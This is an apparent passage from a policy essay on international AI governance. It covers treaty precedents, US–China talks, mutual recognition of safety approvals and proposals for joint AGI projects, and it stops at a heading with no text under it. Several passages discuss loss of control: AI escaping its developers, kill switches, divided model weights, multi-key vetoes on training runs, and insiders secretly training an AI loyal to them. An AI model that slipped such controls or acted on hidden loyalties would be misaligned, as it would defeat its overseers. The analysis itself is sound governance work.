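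The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deployment, but Article V also banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. They point out that the United States withdrew once missile defence began to look viable. By then, in 2002, the treaty had lasted 30 years. In 1972 neither side could have been certain that the technology would disappoint for so long.

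The Washington Naval Treaty is probably the hardest case for this claim. In 1922 battleships were the main measure of naval power, and the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets and stop most new construction for ten years. The treaty had no provision for verification, though a battleship is difficult to hide. The powers kept competing in other kinds of ship, so one can argue that substitutes existed, but they still limited the weapon they considered most important.

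The way that treaty ended supports Salib and Goldstein's worry. Japan had accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain. It came to resent this ratio, demanded equality, and announced in 1934 that it would leave.

So the claim holds up largely because of its qualifications. Whenever states give up a weapon, someone can argue afterwards that it wasn't very powerful or that they had an alternative. The pattern is still a reason for pessimism, since states seem to give up weapons most readily when they can manage without them.

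This objection counts more heavily against the MIRI draft than against a modest minimum standard, because Emery-Xu and colleagues were looking for a precedent for restricting the development of a weapon. A standard that required a three-month safety test would still let every state build the same system after a three-month delay.

AI may also be less useful as a weapon than governments expect. Biological weapons had limited value partly because they could harm the side that used them, and an AI system that escapes its developers' control could do the same. If governments came to believe that losing control was likely, giving up such a system would be more like giving up a biological weapon than a hydrogen bomb. But they would have to believe this before anyone had built the system.

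Some of the proposed penalties would also affect military programmes. A military laboratory needs the same advanced chips as a company, so a ban on chip exports would slow it down even if it had nothing to sell. Trager and colleagues add that military technology usually relies on civilian technology and suppliers, so civilian standards can influence it indirectly. This argument will be weaker if governments start to build frontier models themselves, or if China makes enough good chips of its own.

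Trade penalties also work slowly, and they deter a state only if it expects to be around to suffer them. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving very powerful AI might give the violator so much power that nobody could retaliate. They add that intelligent technology has no precedent, so new kinds of agreement may appear, but they caution against assuming this.

### What states had agreed by December 2026

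The United States and China had made one small agreement about military AI before 2026. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). The agreement covers only that use of AI and doesn't require either country to build AI more carefully.

Loss of control became a subject for the American and Chinese leaders in 2026. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and "runaway AI" as two AI risks for them to address, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. After that meeting, the United States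 announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

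These talks include the two countries that matter most, but they have not produced a common minimum. A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful, because both countries might take the danger more seriously if each learned promptly about the other's accidents.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is more specific, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore skip testing it considered inappropriate without breaking its promise.

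Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent oversight could provide the check that the Paris Call and the US–China talks lack. But Guterres can't compel any country to accept it, and the United States and China haven't yet agreed on what it would enforce.

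## Mutual recognition of national safety approvals

States that can't agree on a common safety test may still agree to recognise each other's approvals. Governments already do this for many kinds of product, but they use the term "mutual recognition" for three different promises. Suppose Britain and Japan want such an agreement.

Japan could accept British test results. If British testers had measured how much a model helps people build biological weapons, Japanese officials would use that measurement instead of repeating it. They would still decide for themselves whether the model was too dangerous to allow.

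Japan could go further and let British assessors judge whether the model meets Japanese law. It would then rely on most or all of their judgement.

Or Japan could accept British rules as equivalent to its own. Any model that was legal in Britain could then be sold in Japan, even if Japanese law was stricter.

| | Whose rules the model must meet | Who decides whether it meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan accepts British test results | Japan's | Japan |
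| Japan accepts British approvals | Japan's | Mainly Britain |
| Japan accepts British rules | Britain's | Britain |
| Common standard | Shared rules | Each country for itself |

When countries share a standard, each can still require its own test, so a developer may have to prove the same thing twice. Mutual recognition removes the second test, and countries can combine it with a common standard.

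### What recognition saves and what it can lower

Suppose states A and B each require an approval that takes two months, and a developer has to finish one before it starts the other. The developer needs four months before it can sell in both states, or two if the states recognise each other's approvals. If the developer could have gone through both approvals at once, recognition saves it the cost of the second one but no time.

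Now suppose B's approval takes only two weeks. A developer in a hurry will apply to B, and B's certificate will be valid in A as well. The table shows how long a developer waits before it can sell in both states.

| | Both approvals take 2 months | A's takes 2 months, B's takes 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition, one after the other | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| No recognition, both at once | 2 months | 2 months |
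| Recognition | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| Recognition with an agreed minimum of 6 weeks | 2 months | 6 weeks |

If the approvals take *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> and the developer can go through both at once, recognition cuts its wait from

max(*t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub>) to min(*t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub>).

Anyone who wants to sell in both states has to pass state A's stricter test unless A recognizes state B's approvals. If it does, passing B's weaker test is enough, and A can't change that by making its own test harder. If the states agree on a minimum of six weeks of testing, B can't test for less than that.

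B's test may be shorter because B has better testers, in which case recognition spreads a good method. But developers would have the same reason to choose B if its test were shorter because it left out the difficult parts.

A could require developers to apply in their home country. This would stop A's developers from seeking an easier approval elsewhere, but it would put them at a disadvantage, because they would wait two months to sell in A while B's developers would wait only two weeks. Without recognition, A could make B's developers take the two-month test before selling there, as the European Union does with foreign companies. A state that recognises a weaker approval therefore puts its own developers at a disadvantage at home as well as abroad.

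Recognition therefore lowers the cost of complying with safety rules, but it can't raise a standard or stop one from falling. For that, states need to agree on a minimum standard. Even then, an approval to sell doesn't cover a model that a company uses only in-house.

### The Cassis de Dijon judgment

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, faced this problem over a blackcurrant liqueur. In 1976 a German company, Rewe, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon from France. The liqueur contained 15 to 20% alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%, so the authorities told Rewe it could not sell the drink in Germany. In *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), the Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, held that the German rule was an illegal obstacle to trade. A member state had to admit drinks "lawfully produced and marketed" in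 another, unless it had an overriding reason such as protecting public health or consumers.

The German government had warned that the lowest limit in any member state would become the common standard. It said that, in an extreme case, one state could legislate for the whole Community without the others knowing. It also complained that makers of weaker drinks had a price advantage, because high taxes made alcohol by far the most expensive ingredient. A careful AI developer could make the same complaint about a rival that saves money on testing.

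The Court of Justice did not deny that the lowest limit might prevail. It held that consumers didn't need a minimum alcohol content to protect them, because they could read the drink's strength on the label.

A label is enough when the buyer bears the risk. Someone who dislikes weak liqueur can read the bottle and choose another. But a label disclosing that a model had only two weeks of testing would not protect a hospital from someone who used the model to attack it. A state would have good grounds to refuse such a model under an exception like the one for public health, so mutual recognition would probably fail for the most dangerous models.

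The ruling also depended on institutions that the United States and China don't share, and no court could make the United States admit a Chinese AI model. The member governments had not yet adopted the common rules for alcohol that the Commission proposed in 1976, but the Court could still make those governments admit each other's drinks.

### Aviation approvals and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's approvals while keeping their own rules. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies. EASA makes its own decision but doesn't repeat all of the FAA's work.

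Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says its staff concentrated on the new features highlighted to them, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. They looked closely at the new engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays. But nobody had adequately flagged MCAS, a function that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, as new or critical. Both agencies approved the aircraft in March 2017.

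In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. The FAA issued emergency instructions to airlines nine days later, and EASA adopted them the same day. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

After the second crash, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max and EASA stopped relying on the FAA's judgement of it. According to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*, EASA's head, Patrick Ky, gave the American authorities four conditions, including that EASA would not delegate the decision and that there would be a broader, independent review of the design.

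That review took more than 20 months. EASA audited Boeing and one of its suppliers, and had its own pilots test the aircraft. It also found that, separately from the sensor problem, a fault in a bundle of wires could move the aircraft's stabiliser without any command from the pilots. EASA required repairs and new training, and banned the aircraft from some high-precision navigation procedures because EASA's simulator tests did not fully support them.

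EASA cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, after the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities had done so. In AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Ky says that the agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects that the FAA approved, and that EASA would now be more independent.

EASA could withdraw its trust without cancelling the whole agreement because it still had engineers and test pilots of its own. But the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator, so it had to rely partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure. A country that closed its AI testing body to save money would have no testers of its own if it stopped trusting a foreign approval. It might also discover the problem too late, because regulators can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas airlines could park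 the 737 MAX after the crashes.

The wiring fault suggests that a second test can be worthwhile. Suppose that two countries' tests each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. A second test adds less if both teams use the same methods or look only where the developer points them, and MCAS got past both agencies. A country therefore gives up more safety by dropping one of the tests when the two are more independent.

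### What exists for AI

Governments have not gone nearly as far with AI, partly because there are few approvals to recognise. In July 2026 a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the same report describes how the administration had begun to decide who could use the newest models.

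The EU AI Act's *Article 39* allows assessment bodies from outside the EU to do the work of "notified bodies", the independent assessors that check certain AI systems before sale. The EU must first have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for European assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This resembles the aviation agreement, because a foreign assessor would apply European rules. The Act's stated aim, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, is to make it easier for countries to recognise each other's assessments, in line with the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization.

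The provision doesn't cover frontier models as such. It belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have a separate chapter. Even among high-risk systems, many never need an outside assessor. The Act's *Article 43* sets out when they do:

- Developers of high-risk biometric systems need one if they haven't fully applied the official technical standards, or if no such standards exist. Otherwise they can choose to assess themselves.
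- Developers assess their own systems in the other sensitive uses that the Act lists.
- For AI in products that already have their own European safety laws, such as lifts, those laws determine whether an outside assessor is necessary.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended many parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 39. The regulation acknowledges delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems. It also postpones the duties for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. So Europe is still building the assessment system that foreign bodies would join.

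National AI safety institutes have moved towards accepting each other's test results. When the American and British institutes signed a memorandum in 2024, they planned to develop tests together, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*), but they did not promise to accept each other's conclusions.

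An international network of AI safety institutes now has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. The network has run joint tests, and in July 2025 it published the results of its third, on AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part.

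A year later the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Much of the guidance is about making tests comparable. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one gives it more computing time or marks its answers differently, so they need to agree on such settings before either can use the other's score.

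Governments also need to see how their counterparts ran a test. The network's members agree that others should, in principle, be able to repeat an evaluation. But AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share as an unsettled question, because details of a test could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Canada's institute has since argued for sharing methods but withholding material such as datasets on biological weapons. A foreign government would therefore have to take the most important results partly on trust.

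*Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed proposal for cooperation between two particular bodies, the EU AI Office and AISI. It suggests, task by task, whether they should work jointly, coordinate, only inform each other, or work separately. As part of their joint work, it suggests they "mutually recognise evaluation results". They would also align how they measure risks and set thresholds, perhaps starting with a memorandum of understanding.

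Thurnherr and colleagues would still let Britain and the EU choose different thresholds. Both could accept that a model reached a certain score on a biology test, even if only one of them tolerated that score. Each side would keep its own rules, so standards wouldn't fall to the weaker of the two. The arrangement could also make use of British testing. AISI had tested 16 models by then, while the AI Office had tested none, and AISI's tests for chemical and biological dangers could help developers show that they comply with European law.

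The EU's AI Office is a regulator but the UK's AISI is not, so there would be no British approval for the EU to recognise, though it could recognise British measurements.

In October 2026 Britain and Canada announced that they would develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices" (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They are also exploring coordinated evaluations. The partnership is closer to mutual recognition than the American memorandum was, but neither country has promised to admit a model because the other approved it.

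### Allies and rivals

A state that accepts a foreign approval saves *S* by not repeating the test. Let *m* be the chance that this lets in a dangerous model that the state's own test would have stopped, and *H* the harm such a model would do. Recognition is worthwhile when

*mH* < *S*.

If the harm is 1,000 times the saving, *m* must be below 0.1%. For an AI system that sorts job applications, *H* may be small enough for an honest foreign test to meet this condition, but even a close ally's test might not meet it for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

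When the approving state is a rival, *m* includes the chance of deliberate cheating. A government that wanted its developers to win could approve a model it knew to be unsafe, and the importing state would have no results of its own to check the approval against. Large states are reluctant to give up the final decision even in aviation, where they mostly want the same thing. China's regulator still had not cleared the 737 MAX when EASA did.

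Rival states could more easily accept each other's test results if they could check them. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so American testers can download one and repeat a Chinese test. However, testers who can do that hardly need the Chinese result. They would need it most for models that a Chinese laboratory keeps in-house, which they can't test.

Mutual recognition is difficult even between allies. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI regained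 access after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work. Still, an American developer can't rely on a British test to open other markets if its own government may block the test.

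These problems look manageable among allies. A group such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU could agree on a minimum standard, accept each other's measurements, and repeat some of the tests on the most dangerous capabilities. Other countries might then follow, especially those with few testers of their own. A small country could do so without joining the group, by announcing that it accepts the group's approvals.

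China would have less reason to follow. If the group's members accepted one another's approvals of any model, a Chinese developer could get a single approval in Japan and sell in every member state. If China joined, the developer would save only that one test. The members could make joining more valuable by limiting recognition to developers from member states. A Chinese company would then need a separate approval in each country. If there were five members and each approval took two months, getting them one after another would take ten months, compared with two for a developer from a member state.

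That would matter only to companies that wanted foreign customers. To pressure the Chinese government itself, the members would need stronger penalties, such as the import bans in the plan to certify whole states.

A more realistic first step with China would be to compare test results without recognising any approvals. Thurnherr and colleagues note that China has had an AI safety institute since early 2025. It and the American institute could run the same test on a publicly available model and compare scores. Neither would have to trust the other or reveal an unreleased model, and if the scores differed, they could find out why before relying on them for anything important.

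## Merging development into one international project

A country that spends three months testing a model falls behind if its rival doesn't wait. If the two countries built the model together and received it on the same day, a three-month test would delay both equally. A joint project would thus remove the penalty for caution between states, as premise 4 claims.

A shared minimum standard and a joint project both delay the two countries equally, but the standard leaves the leading country ahead. In a joint project, neither partner is ahead of the other, however long they test.

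In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that a model is easy to share because it is computer code, and a country can hand over a copy and still have its own. But if the United States and China only promised to share, either could hand over a weaker model and keep its best one secret. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it was the best in the world, because neither country would then have a better model to hide.

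The partners would also pay for safety work only once. If making a model safe costs $2 billion, two countries that build separate models need $4 billion between them. By building one model together, they could save half of that or spend all of it on that model's safety.

A merger relieves the race only under three conditions:

- The serious rivals are members. An American–British project would not end competition with China.
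- Members stop their separate frontier work. Otherwise one of them could take the shared model, improve it at home and pull ahead of its partners.
- Outsiders can't catch up while the project is being careful.

### Four proposals

The philosopher William MacAskill calls his plan, which Forethought published, "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The table compares it with three other plans.

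| | MacAskill | Goldstein and Salib | Belfield | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others may join | The US and China | The US and democratic allies, including Taiwan | Ideally an international body that benefits all nations |
| Ownership | 52% US, 15% other founders, the rest reserved or for sale | Both governments back it; shares not specified | A partnership of governments and companies | The international body controls the computing resources |
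| Who decides | The US on most matters; major decisions need wider support | Not specified | The US, after consulting allies and companies | The body, under international agreements; major powers might hold vetoes |
| Private developers | Some win contracts; large outside training runs need permission | A leading laboratory from each country merges | They join, or wait longer for the best chips | They can't build the most powerful AI without the body |

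MacAskill's plan deals most directly with frontier AI work outside the project. Members would need the project's permission to train a model elsewhere with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and inspectors would check that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that for a lead big enough to let the project stop and start as needed.

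Belfield proposes a partnership that would rely on priority access to chips instead of a ban. He compares it to the American-led programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and get access according to how much they contribute. The partnership would begin with a pilot. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. It could sell its old chips to others once it moved on to the next generation. Private developers outside the partnership could still build smaller models, or products based on the partnership's models.

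Emery-Xu and colleagues' idea also relies on controlling chips, and it revives a 1946 plan for atomic energy. An international body would control enough of the chip supply that no one could build transformative AI alone. States and companies could still write code and analyse data, and inspectors would not have to supervise every state's training runs. If the body got far enough ahead, outsiders might decide not to compete because they would have no hope of winning.

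But a big head start doesn't prevent every danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that if even modest AI could help someone make powerful biological weapons, the world would still need some form of global verification. Controlling chips would also become less effective as training methods improved. They report that in computer vision, the computing power needed to train a given model has halved every six months. At that rate, an outsider could match today's model in two years with a sixteenth of the computing power.

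### An alliance without China

MacAskill proposes that the alliance reward outside countries, including China, for stopping their own frontier work, and end all AI-related trade with those that continue. Countries that stopped would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. If China refused to stop, the alliance would still be racing it.

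Merging Western projects might make the race with China worse. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson expect that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the project's models. It might also merge its own laboratories, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If Western leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

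In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra enmity could cancel the benefit of a merger. With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.6, three teams that don't know anyone's capability run a 44% risk of disaster. If two of them merge and enmity rises to 0.9, the risk is still 44%. In general, merging three teams into two doesn't reduce the risk if enmity rises by half.

The main argument for merging is that pooling chips could give the alliance a much larger lead, and so more time to be careful. By Parrack's figures, if the United States and China each merged their own laboratories, the American project would have nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival, up from 3.5 times. By the square-root rule, American research would go from 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research to 3 times as fast, even before the allies added any chips. Hadshar and Davidson warn, however, that a merged project would be more bureaucratic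 and might innovate less, and that China might merge its laboratories more quickly and efficiently.

Belfield thinks that including allies would reassure China. A single government could plan a surprise attack with advanced AI in secret, but it would struggle to do so if it had to persuade several allies and companies first. The partnership would also have to tell its members when each training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use, and it could share some of that information with China. This could reduce China's fear of a sudden attack, but it probably wouldn't do much to reduce its resentment, because Belfield's plan would also keep China away from the frontier by restricting its access to chips.

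Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies as much as it might seem. Regulation could restrain the companies without a merger, and teams inside the project might race one another. Companies also compete on safety, by examining each other's systems and publishing research that makes them look responsible, and a merger would end that competition.

A joint laboratory can add a competitor. In December 2026 seven European countries launched the non-profit European Future AI Lab (EFAI), with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The French president's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes its purpose as advancing "sovereign" European research. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027 and aims to reduce Europe's reliance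 on American and Chinese providers (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Emmanuel Macron said at a Paris conference of European leaders that week that he was convinced "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). The United States and China, the two leading countries, are outside the laboratory, and its members want to catch up with them.

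### A laboratory with China

Goldstein and Salib imagine the two main rivals, the United States and China, working on the same project. For example, OpenAI and DeepSeek could merge into "OpenSeek", with the best researchers from both countries and the AI investments of both governments. OpenSeek would build one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to the country's politics and values.

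They reject disarmament, the usual way to end an arms race. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but giving up advanced AI also means giving up the new medicines and wealth it might bring. The joint laboratory they propose would let both countries have those benefits while keeping the balance of power between them.

The proposal is weaker at preventing separate frontier work. It merges one leading laboratory from each country and relies on the merged laboratory, OpenSeek, remaining the best in the world. Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot could continue developing their own models. If Google pulled ahead of OpenSeek, the United States would again have a model that China lacked, and OpenSeek would be under pressure to hurry. To prevent this, both governments would have to stop the other developers or absorb them, as MacAskill's plan requires of its members.

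If they did, outsiders would be less of a problem than for any allied project, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor is probably a couple of years behind. OpenSeek could stay ahead despite delays that would end an American project's lead.

The United States may find the term about chips the hardest to accept. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. They reason that the best model is little use to a country with hardly any chips to run it on. If Parrack's nine-to-one ratio also holds for inference, an equal split would give each country five of every ten units, so the United States would have to give up four of its nine or wait for China to acquire many more chips. Either would mean abandoning the purpose of American export controls.

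A simple calculation shows why the two countries would see the project differently. Suppose each country values winning the race at 1, sharing the result at 0.6, losing at 0 and a disaster at −1. Suppose also that the United States has an 80% chance of winning, that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster (the figure Roussel and colleagues use), and that either a shared standard or a joint laboratory would eliminate that risk.

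| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Shared minimum standard | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Joint laboratory | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both countries do better in a joint laboratory than in a race. China does best with the joint laboratory, but the United States does best with a shared standard, which lets it keep its lead. So if the standard and the laboratory are equally safe and reliable, the United States has no reason to choose the laboratory unless China refuses the standard. If the United States valued sharing at only 0.5, it would rather race than join the laboratory. If it also thought a disaster was twice as bad, racing would be worth 0.38, and it would join.

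In general, if sharing is worth *s*, the chance of winning is *w*, the risk of disaster is *r* and the cost of a disaster is *D*, a country should prefer the laboratory to the race when

*s* > *w*(1 − *r*) − *rD*.

Belfield calls a joint American–Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage and theft. Goldstein and Salib see the same exchange of knowledge as an advantage. Researchers from rival companies already swap ideas at Silicon Valley parties, which the companies regard as a problem, but two countries that want to advance together would benefit from such leaks. The underlying disagreement is about whether the United States should keep its lead. People will want to guard the secrets if they think that lead makes the world safer, but share them if they think it could provoke a war.

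Neither government seems close to accepting the idea. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue they announced in September is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". This does not commit either country to sharing its researchers, chips or best model.

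### Who would control it

A project without competitors could become very powerful. Hadshar and Davidson worry that it would sell its services to fewer people at higher prices, because nobody could undercut it. They also fear that a small group inside the project might attempt a coup by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them, and that few people outside would have the expertise to notice. The project would also work more closely with the American government than any single company would if there were several, so the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

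They suggest limiting what the project may do. For example, it could train and test the basic models but have to share them with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But they admit that such limits are less robust than competition, because customers can leave a company that serves them badly, while limits on a monopoly work only if somebody enforces them. They are very uncertain, but their best guess is that merging Western development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think how well governments design the project matters more than whether there is one project or several.

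*AI centralization and the one ring*, a forum essay, agrees that several projects could ease many of these worries. It argues that if one project came to dominate, designing the institution that governed it could be "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history".

MacAskill's plan has the most detailed answer to this problem. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These decisions include which company to hire, when to release a model, and what values to give it. One aim is to keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

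With nine founders, a major decision would need six to agree, so any four could block it. The United States could block one by itself, because the other shareholders have at most 48% of the votes. Even if China bought the whole 23% on offer and could also vote the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, its 33% would fall just short of the third needed to stop the founders. A Chinese government that wanted real influence over decisions would therefore have little reason to buy shares.

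Companies could also buy shares, but without voting rights. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds, so only the rule about six founders would still restrain it.

Voting rules may not restrain a country that has the project's data centres on its territory. Half of them would be in the United States, partly to persuade it to join, and MacAskill considers the risk that it might seize them once they had produced AGI. To prevent this, the leaders of every founding member would have a kill switch for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed.

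Dividing a model's weights protects it in storage, but a data centre has to put them together to run it. The host country could then copy the weights, unless the chips can hide them from the people who operate them, and a kill switch would be no use against a copy held elsewhere. In the annotated version of his plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not tolerate kill switches at all. A milder form of kill switch would give each founder a share of the chips, which it could destroy if the others broke the agreement. He also writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project, because he now thinks that AI may improve itself less explosively and that ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

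Emery-Xu and colleagues propose shared vetoes over training itself. Researchers are exploring whether a large training run could require "keys" from several major powers, much as launching a nuclear weapon can require two people. If the technology works, no partner could secretly train a stronger model on the project's machines. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's machines than to their own, which is an argument for a joint project over limits on national ones.

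Giving every partner a veto could stall a large project. Suppose each partner is 90% likely to approve a given training run, independently of the others. Two partners would both approve 81% of runs, but nine would all approve only 39%. If approval from any six of the nine were enough, 99% of runs could go ahead, but no single partner could stop a run it considered dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest, more crudely, building the data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could threaten to destroy them with conventional weapons if another took control. This might work in a small neutral country, but it would work badly in the United States, because an attack on data centres there would be an attack on a nuclear power.

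Partners could also compete for control and knowledge inside the project. Each would want its own scientists in the most important jobs, to influence the AI and to learn how to build it alone if the project broke up. A partner with a secret programme at home could use its veto to delay the joint one. Stopping separate frontier work therefore matters even when every partner has a veto.

Making the project temporary could limit the damage if it is badly designed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends an explicitly interim arrangement for the first AGI project, and MacAskill's draft treaty would require a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a government that had gained great power from the interim project might refuse to give that power up.

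### Leaks and missed errors

A project that was 8 months ahead would immediately lose its research lead, and the time it had gained for safety work, if a spy stole its model. A merger would leave fewer security systems to attack and more money to defend them, but it would also create a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project might be harder to protect than several small ones, because it would have more buildings and employees. They can't tell whether a merger would make theft more or less likely overall.

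Belfield would put the partnership's data centres in the United States and have the American security services guard them. Staff might have to undergo intrusive background checks and work in windowless rooms without their phones, which would make hiring harder and slow research. Belfield thinks the United States could still trust its allies, with whom it already shares highly sensitive intelligence. Excluding allies would not have kept American nuclear secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, the spy usually cited against trusting allies, was a German-born physicist with British citizenship, but several of the other atomic spies were Americans.

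Merging developers also removes outsiders who might catch a mistake. Competing companies have the expertise to find flaws in each other's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. If the only frontier developer overlooks a dangerous flaw, there may be nobody else who understands the technology well enough to find it.

A project could try to replace that scrutiny with internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is about a project run by the American government, but most of its ideas would suit an international one. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Both senior leaders and technical staff could order an emergency pause. At each major checkpoint, work could resume only after the project had made a positive case that it was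 safe to do so.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who measure risks from those who manage them, and create a board of technical experts with legal power to stop a new model. Employees who disagreed could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them. Emergency plans would cover an attempt by insiders to seize power.

She suggests modelling the channel for urgent warnings on a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast channel helps only if somebody notices the danger, and people whose careers depend on the project may be slower to notice it than a competitor would be.

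One advantage of an international project over a national one is that an employee who distrusted its leaders could warn another member government. Belfield expects that allies would demand evidence about risks before committing money, so the project would have to discuss its decisions with people outside its hierarchy. In his version, though, the United States makes the final decision, and an ally that disagrees can only object or leave. Founding members would have more power in MacAskill's version, where four of them could stop a release.

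## Which arrangement states could trust

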